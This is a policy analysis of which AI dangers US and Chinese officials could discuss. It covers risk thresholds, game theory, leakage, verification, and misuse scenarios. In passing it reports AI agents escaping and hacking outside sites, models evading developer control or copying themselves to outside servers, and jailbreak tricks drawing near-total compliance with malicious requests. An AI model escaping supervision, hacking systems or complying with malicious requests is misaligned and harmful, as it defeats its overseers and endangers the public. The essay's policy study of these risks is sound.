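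Developers in both countries already analyse how AI could lead to severe harm. In an earlier version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind proposed identifying the capabilities that call for extra precautions by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to such harm. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) assessed models for Shanghai AI Lab by asking where a system would run, who or what would pose the threat, and which capability would make the harm possible.

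An official can apply the same idea by listing the steps that would lead to a danger, with the best evidence that each could happen. The danger is foreseeable if every step has some evidence and none requires a capability far beyond today's models.

Evaluations are the easiest evidence to get. They measure what a model can do under test conditions, but not whether anyone would use it that way, and reassuring results go out of date quickly. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues found that none of the models they tested had crossed even the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The following May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades.

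Incidents are stronger evidence because they involve real safeguards and real mistakes. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, that its internal models had also hacked outside sites. A near miss, meaning an incident that could have become a catastrophe but didn't, may also show which safeguard worked. The July break-ins were near misses for a scenario in which an escaped agent reaches a power company, although officials would still need evidence that the agent could do lasting damage there. Outsiders probably know about only a fraction of near misses, since companies and armed forces have good reasons to keep theirs secret.

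The payments scenario does fairly well on this test. The gang could easily get an open-weight model, and the model's refusals may be weak to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used common tricks (The Decoder, 2026). Models have found flaws that had long gone unnoticed, and the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world by itself in 2017. The weakest step is the last, which assumes that banks in both countries depend on the same software. The drafters would have to ask the banks whether they do.

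### Catastrophic

SB 53 has exact figures. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also gives "more than 50 people". The model must be involved in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
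- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum lists these kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. The enacted text also requires a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so a model that helped someone design a weapon too weak to cause either would not qualify.

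The thresholds in the Californian definition are too low for diplomats to adopt unchanged. A factory fire can injure 51 people, and $1 billion is about 0.003 percent of a year's American output. The thresholds suit a law that makes companies publish safety plans and report incidents, where a false alarm does little harm.

The definition is also too narrow. The payments scenario might not qualify, because people direct the gang's model and a court might not treat late wages as damage to property. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would probably not cover an American military system that started a battle by mistake.

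Chinese experts have drawn the line in other ways. Two bodies under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the grade depends on how people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, according to a China.com.cn commentary by Xie Hui of the China Institute of International Studies (2026).

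Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, wrote the framework that Chen and colleagues applied. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. If a model crosses the red line, the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend work on the model or withdraw it.

| Text | Status | What it measures | Highest threshold |
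|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law in California | Damage from one incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Framework 2.0 | Chinese guidance, not binding | Use, intelligence and scale of a system | "Extremely serious risk" |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Voluntary framework | What a model can do, and in whose hands | Red line |

These thresholds measure different things, so nobody can convert one into another. Negotiators would do better to start from damage, since their governments would have to respond to it. An event might qualify if it killed thousands of people, or if a whole country lost payments, electricity or hospital care for several days.

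Any such figure is arbitrary, and the delegations might choose another. Agreeing on a figure before anyone proposes a scenario matters more than which figure they choose. Otherwise each delegation will be tempted to pick a threshold that its own scenarios meet.

### Shared

A danger is shared if each government would want to prevent it even if the other did nothing. The two countries need not suffer equally. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) relays the argument that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would affect the world roughly as the COVID pandemic did. If so, Washington has its own reasons to want Chinese factories protected.

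A government may want to prevent an event but still be unwilling to take a precaution against it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps separate three situations that negotiators could easily confuse. In the tables below, each government decides whether to take a precaution. The first number in each cell ranks the result for the United States and the second ranks it for China, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rankings are illustrative.

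In a harmony of interest, each government gains by acting, regardless of what the other does. For example, each benefits from fixing flaws in its own banking software.

| Harmony | China acts | China does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US acts | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| US does nothing | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by acting whatever China does, with a payoff of 4 rather than 2 if China acts and 3 rather than 1 if it doesn't. Publishing research on keeping AI systems under control may be a real example. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to do this, and thinks the United States might want to share some of its research even if China published nothing, because Chinese models could become safer as a result.

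The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The US and Chinese governments may face a similar choice about whether to tell each other about their own serious AI incidents. If both do, both get early warnings, but a government that does it alone gives its rival material for propaganda.

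| Stag hunt | China acts | China does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US acts | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US does nothing | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government is now better off reporting incidents only if the other does too. Both could end up reporting, or both could stay silent, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone.

Each government's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will act. If the rankings are treated as amounts and Washington thinks China will act with probability *p*, acting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Doing nothing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Acting is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If the two governments promised not to exploit each other's reports, and this raised the value of acting alone from 1 to 1.5, acting would be better when *p* is above one third.

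The prisoner's dilemma looks similar but is much harder to solve. Giving up a useful weapon is the classic case.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China acts | China does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US acts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US does nothing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each government does better by doing nothing, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both acted.

An official can tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma by asking what her government would do if it were certain that the other government would keep its side of the bargain. Her government would keep its own side in a stag hunt, but would still want to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's argument that America can't pause because China won't fits either game. The Center for American Progress thought Chinese cooperation might or might not change his calculation.

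Opening talks can help with the two easier games. Where interests are in harmony, the delegations only have to learn from each other. In a stag hunt, they can build each government's confidence that the other will act, which makes acting worthwhile. Promises alone may not be enough, because even a government that plans to do nothing gains if the other acts (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has a motive to promise. A visible first step, such as reporting an incident unasked, is more convincing. Escaping a prisoner's dilemma usually requires a way to detect cheating and a penalty that outweighs the gain from it, and the two governments have neither for AI.

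Precautions against a single danger can involve all three games. Suppose both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen. Each country benefits from screening domestic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, whatever the other does. Exchanging warnings about suspects works best if both do it. But if a country holds back a popular model, its companies could lose customers, so each government would prefer that the other held back its models instead. Talks could start with DNA screening and warnings, and leave the models for later.

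### What official documents show about shared interests

Siddiqui and colleagues' study of 44 documents is the most systematic attempt to find out which concerns the two countries share. They took government texts from the Digital Policy Alert database and a Concordia AI report on China, then added papers from AI companies. They concentrated on national documents from 2023 onwards and left out international declarations, to see how each country sets its priorities before a domestic audience. Thirteen of the 30 Chinese documents come from companies, compared with three of the 14 American ones.

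The researchers extracted 430 passages and assigned them to categories of risk and governance adapted from AGORA. Two of them independently graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They found strong overlap on two risks of ordinary product quality: users know too little about the AI systems they deal with, and the systems are unreliable. Overlap was only moderate on "dangerous capabilities", a potentially catastrophic category that includes help with weapons, hacking and self-replication. It was also moderate on bias, robustness, cybersecurity and the difficulty of explaining a model's output.

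The grades are judgements, and the team did not formally measure agreement between coders. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, so Biden's rescinded order strongly influences the results. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground doesn't necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable.

The two countries can also use similar words for different concerns. Documents from both mention dangerous chemicals. Biden's order treated the risk as how much more an attacker could do with an AI system than with the internet alone. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading "content security", which also covered gambling and pornography. Its test could show that a model produces forbidden text, but not whether the text makes a weapon easier to build.

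Chinese wording has since moved closer to the American concern. Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI systems to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to exclude such information from training data. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the framework is meant to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and companies. That makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners would be. Chinese officials also acted quickly on version 1.0, publishing a draft plan for the necessary technical standards within four months.

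Binding rules are even better evidence, and they suggest different priorities. Sheehan and Singer find that China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. Controlling such content was still the regulators' main focus in 2026, ahead of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

American statements have been no more reliable a guide to policy. Vice President JD Vance declared that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the Trump administration largely avoided the word "safety". Yet by September 2026 the same administration was running what amounted to a secret licensing system for frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress. Anyone comparing only the two governments' vocabulary would have concluded that they were moving apart.

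Negotiators can accept different motives as long as both governments want to prevent the same event. The Communist Party may fear runaway AI mainly because it could threaten the Party's own rule, but that motive gives it little reason to care whether an American bank's algorithm treats customers fairly.

### Security threats and technological competition

On 30 August 2026, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set out terms for the AI talks. Chinese authorities often use the account to signal official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post called for a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", which it insisted all the parties must draw jointly. It also demanded that Washington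 first prove that its safety, disclosure and audit rules bind American companies.

The Center for American Progress advised the United States to accept the distinction as the basis for talks, starting with a narrow definition that the two sides could widen later. It thought the demand about American companies had mostly been met already. The US government had kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

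The distinction is useful, but each side has an incentive to call its rival's success a threat. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". He proposed measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry objected. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI as a national security threat, mentions in its opening summary that Chinese developers set prices to undercut American competitors, though this is a problem for shareholders.

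Chinese institutions invite the same suspicion. According to CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, China's National Vulnerability Database announced that it had found a "backdoor" in Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was a security measure, a trade measure or both.

In the China.com.cn commentary, Xie asks whether people should judge a risk by how someone uses a technology or by who has it. Negotiators could test for this by swapping the two countries in the description of a danger. If American officials would be just as alarmed if the company were American instead of Chinese, and Chinese officials would be just as alarmed if it were Chinese instead of American, the danger doesn't depend on who is ahead.

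This test is too strict for defence planning, which has to treat a rival's advantages, such as better missiles, as real threats. Amodei's argument about a Chinese lead in AI describes the same kind of threat. But neither country can expect the other to help prevent its own success, so these threats aren't shared and would be a bad place to begin the talks.

### Hard cases

#### Model distillation

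Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. The Next Web reported that Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctioning developers who stole intellectual property, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. The ministry also denies that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale, according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

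Distillation is foreseeable, but its direct harm is lost revenue and a shorter American lead, which is neither catastrophic nor shared. If one American company distilled another's model, the second company would treat it as a legal matter. A distilled model could still be dangerous if it acquired the original's knowledge of weapons without its refusals. In that case, the delegations should discuss an attack carried out with the copy, which they could do without agreeing on where its training data came from.

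#### Open-weight releases

Open-weight models are a harder case because Chinese and American experts both recognise the danger. Framework 2.0 warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. The Carnegie Endowment also argues that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

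Limits on releasing open models would be much more contentious. Open models are central to China's AI strategy, and the Center for American Progress reports that the US government held back from acting against Chinese open models after American technology companies objected. Each government might well prefer that only the other's companies hold back, which would make the problem a prisoner's dilemma. A release therefore works better as one step in a scenario about misuse than as a separate agenda item. Officials could then discuss what developers should test before releasing a model, without first deciding whether companies should release open models at all.

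#### Political deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened. Fake videos of leaders are easy to foresee, and each government would want to stop fakes of its own leaders, but most would do harm well short of a catastrophe.

American and Chinese interests in controlling AI persuasion and fakes overlap only in part. Siddiqui and colleagues found widespread concern in the United States about AI systems that persuade people, and limited recognition of the problem in China, although Chinese regulators have long controlled algorithms that can sway public opinion. Documents from both countries favour labelling AI-generated content. But Beijing restricts political speech that American law protects, so a joint rule on harmful fakes would soon lead to an argument about censorship. A forged order or a fake video of an attack could be a foreseeable, catastrophic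 and shared danger if it reached commanders during a military confrontation. It would then belong with other errors that might start a war.

#### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Such weapons could do catastrophic damage in a war, but each government may want its own while fearing the other's, which makes giving them up a prisoner's dilemma.

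Officials also have to separate what a machine might do one day from what an army has deployed. In the China.com.cn commentary, Xie replies to a Reuters report on China's military interest in humanoid robots. Xie points out that Reuters found no evidence of armed humanoids in active Chinese units, and that the US Army is exploring similar machines. Xie wants the same standards for all countries on human control, misjudgement, responsibility and international law.

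Misjudgement is the most promising of these dangers for opening talks. Suppose an autonomous vessel mistakes a coastguard ship for an attacker and fires, although its government did not want a fight. That government would want to prevent the mistake even if its rival took no precautions, because the mistake could start a war. The government could test its weapons more thoroughly without giving any up.

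## Which dangers officials can discuss safely and act on

Even a foreseeable, catastrophic and shared danger can leave two delegations with nothing useful to do in a meeting. Four more criteria concern the conversation itself:

- **Safe to discuss:** officials can talk about the danger in useful detail without giving away dangerous knowledge or state secrets.
- **Deliverable:** the talks can end in an action that the officials present have the authority to take.
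- **Observable:** the other side can notice whether they took it.
- **Separable:** they can settle the matter without first settling chips or tariffs.

### What talking can give away

Shortly before the Geneva session, *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) asked what American and Chinese experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information. It distinguishes two kinds of leak. Proliferation spreads knowledge of how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) abilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure reveals how strong a country's AI already is, when its government wanted to keep that quiet. With missiles, explaining how to make one fly further would be proliferation, and accidentally revealing the range of one's own would be disclosure.

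Safety talks can cause proliferation because many safety methods also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score better. The same training can make a model avoid harm or do whatever else its owner wants. Sharing tests carries a similar risk. Testers often look for a dangerous ability by trying hard to bring it out, with clever prompts or extra training, so a full description of the test partly explains how to bring out that ability.

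Talks can reveal sensitive information even when no one shares technical details. If American delegates keep returning to AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. News that a developer has suddenly tightened its security could have the same effect. Guest and Williams warn that a rival could use such knowledge to decide where to invest or which weak systems to attack. It might also act more boldly once it knows more about what it faces.

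An agenda made of scenarios is awkward because a delegation that proposes a scenario reveals a worry. Delegations can reduce the problem by building each scenario from published incidents and test results, and by including some scenarios about which they have no inside information. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend setting rules against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who will follow those rules, and focusing on concepts.

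Anything one government reveals in the talks can serve as intelligence for the other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials value the talks partly for what Washington could learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them a reason to send diplomats who have few technical secrets to reveal. That would repeat the mismatch at Geneva.

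#### How much leakage to accept

Singer would keep prompts for extracting sensitive data and specialist biological knowledge out of the talks. These limits guard against proliferation but do less to prevent disclosure, since a delegate can reveal how capable a model is without quoting a prompt. Singer would also have the US government consult frontier developers, who know best which remarks would reveal something sensitive, while remembering that these companies have their own interests.

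Sheehan judges leakage by comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. His example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is only an illustration, since nobody can measure either quantity that way. Suppose American officials think a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster that reaches the United States. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter less risk, the technique would cut that chance to 3 percent, but the United States would face a rival whose model was 2 percent more capable. That is probably a good trade-off if officials worry mainly about an accident, and a poor one if they worry mainly about China using the model to do harm deliberately.

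RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect greater risk from sharing safety technology, which is that people use safer machines for more dangerous jobs. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did not share the locks with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. China might likewise put a more reliable model into military systems sooner.

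RAND considers non-technical subjects such as risk management and incident reporting safer topics. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it.

#### A ranking of topics

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to which subjects are riskiest to cooperate on. The 22 researchers, who include Singer, rated four areas of work against four risks. The risks are that cooperation could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

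| Area of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
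| Infrastructure: shared computing and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude only that protocols and verification are easier areas than the other two. The table's more detailed ranking comes from comparing their grades. Those grades are judgements, and the paper does not weigh them against the benefits of cooperating, so a low ranking is no reason to avoid a subject.

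A common definition of an AI incident would count as a protocol, so writing the rules for the incident channel is about the safest work the two governments could do together. Bessent's plan to exchange best practice on testing models is riskier, though much depends on which tests the delegations discuss.

Guest and Williams separate tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests of evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. Learning how to draw out a model's offensive abilities could help a rival build a weapon. A rival has much less use for a model that escapes supervision, so officials can share more about how they test for that. But these methods may still help developers build better AI agents in general.

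### What the people in the room can deliver

In September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The payments scenario would suit these officials well because they can call in bankers. A scenario about an accidental naval battle would need a different delegation, since these officials cannot tell an admiral how an autonomous vessel should identify its targets.

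Officials can test a proposed result by writing it as a sentence that names an office, an action and a date. Bessent could agree for his side to "By 1 March, each finance ministry will name an official who can say within six hours whether a payments failure looks like an attack." No single office could carry out "The two governments will keep powerful AI away from terrorists", because it would need action from developers, police forces and several ministries, and no delegate could say when it was done.

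Experience seems to make people more cautious about what official talks can achieve. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on them. The seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China gave only two topics more than a 50 percent chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The other six, who came from unofficial talks or AI safety work, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and comes from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so it is weak evidence. Still, both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about whether governments could make progress on them.

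### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. The agreement followed a year and a half of American pressure. The Justice Department indicted Chinese military officers for economic espionage in 2014, and by August 2015 the administration was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* described China as apparently rattled by the threat of sanctions.

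The best-known clause of the September 2015 US-China cyber agreement committed each government not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* summarises a clause that received less attention, in which the two governments promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of those answers.

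#### Why nobody could check intent

Suppose an American company discovers that hackers have copied its design for a jet engine, and investigators trace the break-in to a Chinese military unit. That would not show that China had broken the pledge, because, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, the two leaders had tacitly accepted that states would go on hacking for national security. China's air force wants good engines, and so do Chinese companies that build airliners. Whether the theft was forbidden depends on why someone ordered it and who received the design, and the evidence on both points is inside the Chinese state.

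The word "knowingly" weakens the clause further, since a government can claim that hackers acted without its knowledge. Beijing could not verify American motives either. Obama said the United States did not spy for commercial gain, but Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance had given China grounds to doubt him.

The clause on requests for help is much easier to check. An American official who asks for help will know within days whether anyone has replied, and can judge whether the reply is useful without knowing the motives of Chinese officials.

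#### Whether it worked

Kimmel considers the pledge a failure, but others have argued that it worked for a time. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that it had seen far fewer successful break-ins by groups based in China. But it said the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and suggested that reforms in the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure had all contributed. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two men over a long hacking campaign and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. American officials accused Beijing of breaking its pledge, which China denied.

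The pledge may have helped to keep down a kind of hacking that was already declining, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how much. Careful hackers also leave fewer traces, so the number of detected break-ins could fall while the amount stolen stayed the same. The threat of sanctions also makes the episode a poor guide to what a promise achieves on its own.

#### Promises the other side can see

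Officials drafting an AI commitment can avoid the trouble with "intent" by describing something the other government would notice in the ordinary course of events. The following pairs illustrate this.

| Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|
| Neither government will knowingly help criminals misuse AI | Each will answer a request to trace an AI-run attack within 24 hours |
| Each will take dangerous capabilities seriously | Each will publish the rule that says which tests developers must run |
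| Each will act responsibly if it finds a serious software flaw | Each will tell a named contact about flaws in an agreed list of banking software |

The last example is only partly observable, because if one government found a flaw and kept it secret for its own hackers to use, the other might not find out until later, if at all.

Closer checks bring back the problem of leaks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an inspector who enters a data centre to count its chips may also learn how it is protected. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI, so the opening round should favour actions that need no inspection.

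### Trading chips for safety

Some people think the best way to get China to act on AI safety is to offer it something in return. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants Washington to consider loosening its export controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says they have not stopped China from building powerful AI, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

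Sheehan objects that safety is a continuing problem, and that a government will solve it only if it wants to. A half-hearted effort made as a concession won't work, and he thinks Washington should walk away if that is all Chinese officials are offering. Trading chips for safety would also be lopsided, because China could count the chips as they arrived, while the United States would struggle to tell whether Chinese developers had become more careful. And if governments can trade safety measures for concessions, each has a reason to hold back precautions it would otherwise have taken for its own sake.

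American negotiators might not be able to deliver the chips either. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included a measure giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks. They think China should not use the talks to obtain chips, and the United States likewise should not use them to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

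An obvious objection is that this agenda gives China little reason to come. Greer said the September talks excluded controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Stanciuc says Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Triolo warned in May that publicly portraying Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying would make technical safety talks harder.

Chris McGuire draws the opposite lesson. He thinks China sees American eagerness to talk as a chance to extract concessions, and he would combine the talks with tighter controls. Anthropic also wants tighter controls, arguing that companies in both countries would rush to release products if Chinese models caught up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, though that does not make its argument wrong.

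It is unclear how much Beijing would concede in return for chips. After the May summit, Trump said China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip "because they chose not to", according to Fudan University. MacCarthy believes the Chinese authorities would rather accept a temporary gap in quality than depend permanently on American suppliers. Yet looser export controls were among Xi's leading requests in September. These positions would be consistent if Beijing wants the most advanced chips and the machines to make its own, but is less interested in what Washington will currently sell.

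China can still gain from talks that don't give it chips. Preventing a truly shared danger would be reason enough to take part, and getting an early warning or avoiding a false accusation would also be useful. Access to American models for defence would be worth more. Anthropic gave 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos to help them secure their software, but none was Chinese, and the company's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander regard such access as politically impossible for now. Washington could instead tell China about particular flaws in software that both countries use, and ask China to do the same. Each disclosure would make both countries safer, though Washington's would also reveal something about what American models can find.

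Events in the autumn of 2026 tested whether the two subjects can be kept separate. In November, a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy strengthened support in Washington for tighter controls. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that it had ended already faint hopes for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive, and the presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen days after the controls tightened. But there is no public sign of a working session, so it is too early to say that the substance of the dialogue survived too.

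Chips can come up in a scenario even when they are off the agenda. In the payments case, the gang runs its model on rented American servers, so someone will propose that cloud companies check their customers more closely. Chinese officials would probably see the proposal as an extension of November's controls on rented chips. The delegations would do better to start with the flaw in the banking software.

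### A shared danger with nothing to negotiate

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to break into the control systems of a regional electricity grid and damages equipment that takes weeks to replace. Hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, and thousands of people die. This danger is foreseeable and catastrophic, and both the United States and China face it.

The two delegations would nevertheless find it very hard to discuss the danger AI poses to digital infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating this danger may require detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival. American officials already accuse Chinese hackers of planting malware in US power systems, and are unlikely to tell Chinese officials which substations are weakest.

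The delegates could not fix the grid's weaknesses themselves, because thousands of American utilities, many of them private, would have to replace old equipment over several years. China could not verify this work without inspecting the grid, and an inspection would show it what to attack. Some of the new equipment might also come from Chinese factories, which would bring tariffs into the talks.

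The delegations could still discuss part of the scenario by limiting it to the day of an attack. For example, an American grid operator might see an attack coming from servers in China, and Washington might ask Beijing to shut them down. The request would reveal little more than a few internet addresses. If Beijing sends an official with authority over network operators to the talks, that official can promise to answer such requests within hours, and the Americans will see whether the traffic stops. This would not make the grid any less vulnerable, so each country would still have to strengthen its own.

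## An attack by a non-state group using AI

Proposals for US-China talks about terrorists and criminals focus on biological weapons and hacking that disables essential services. The table gives a scenario for each. Both scenarios omit technical detail, which delegates don't need in order to decide what their governments would do.

| | Biological attack | Attack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five people who want to cause mass deaths, one of whom studied biology at university | A ransomware gang that wants money and works from several countries |
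| AI system | An open-weight model whose refusals the group has trained away | AI agents, running on a similar model, that can break into networks with little supervision |
| Trigger | A company that makes DNA to order turns the group away, and the group tries a supplier in the other country | The gang breaks into a company that maintains hospital software in both countries |
| Path to harm | The model helps the group plan its work and correct mistakes. The group makes and releases a contagious virus, and travellers carry it to both countries before doctors recognise it | The agents spread from the company to its customers and lock patient records and pharmacy systems. Hospitals turn emergencies away for a week, and patients die |
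| Decisions | Whether to pass on the first supplier's suspicions (days); whether to share samples and say that an outbreak looks deliberate (hours) | Whether to name the faulty software, shut down servers at the other government's request, and believe its denials (one day) |

The scenario could involve an attack on banks or a power grid instead of hospitals. Switching to banks would change little, but switching to a power grid would make the talks harder because neither government will describe its own grid to a rival.

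### Why officials would start here

Bessent's stated aim for the dialogue in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This aim suits Washington because the United States would give up nothing, and security that keeps a model from terrorists would also help keep it from Chinese competitors.

On the Chinese side, Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, with hacking and biology as the logical starting points. Experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings, so she thinks the main obstacles are political. She notes that the chair's statement at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July called for cooperation against AI abuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. The statement does not bind Beijing, but Chinese officials can cite it to raise the subject without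 appearing to accept an American agenda.

Xiao proposes protected classes of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists", which are more specific than anything either government has published. A negative list covers only what is forbidden, so the two governments would not have to agree on what counts as responsible hacking. It might have just two entries, such as locking hospital systems and tampering with payments between banks.

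Xiao presents these lists as a measure against non-state actors, but ransomware gangs wouldn't be party to them. The lists could only restrain the two governments, or oblige each to act against gangs on its own territory. Her proposal is therefore more ambitious than it looks, and American officials who believe Chinese hackers are already inside the US power system would want to know which commitment she means.

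### How much models help with biology

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with an AI system than with the internet alone. Uplift is large for tasks done on a computer but much harder to find for tasks done in a laboratory.

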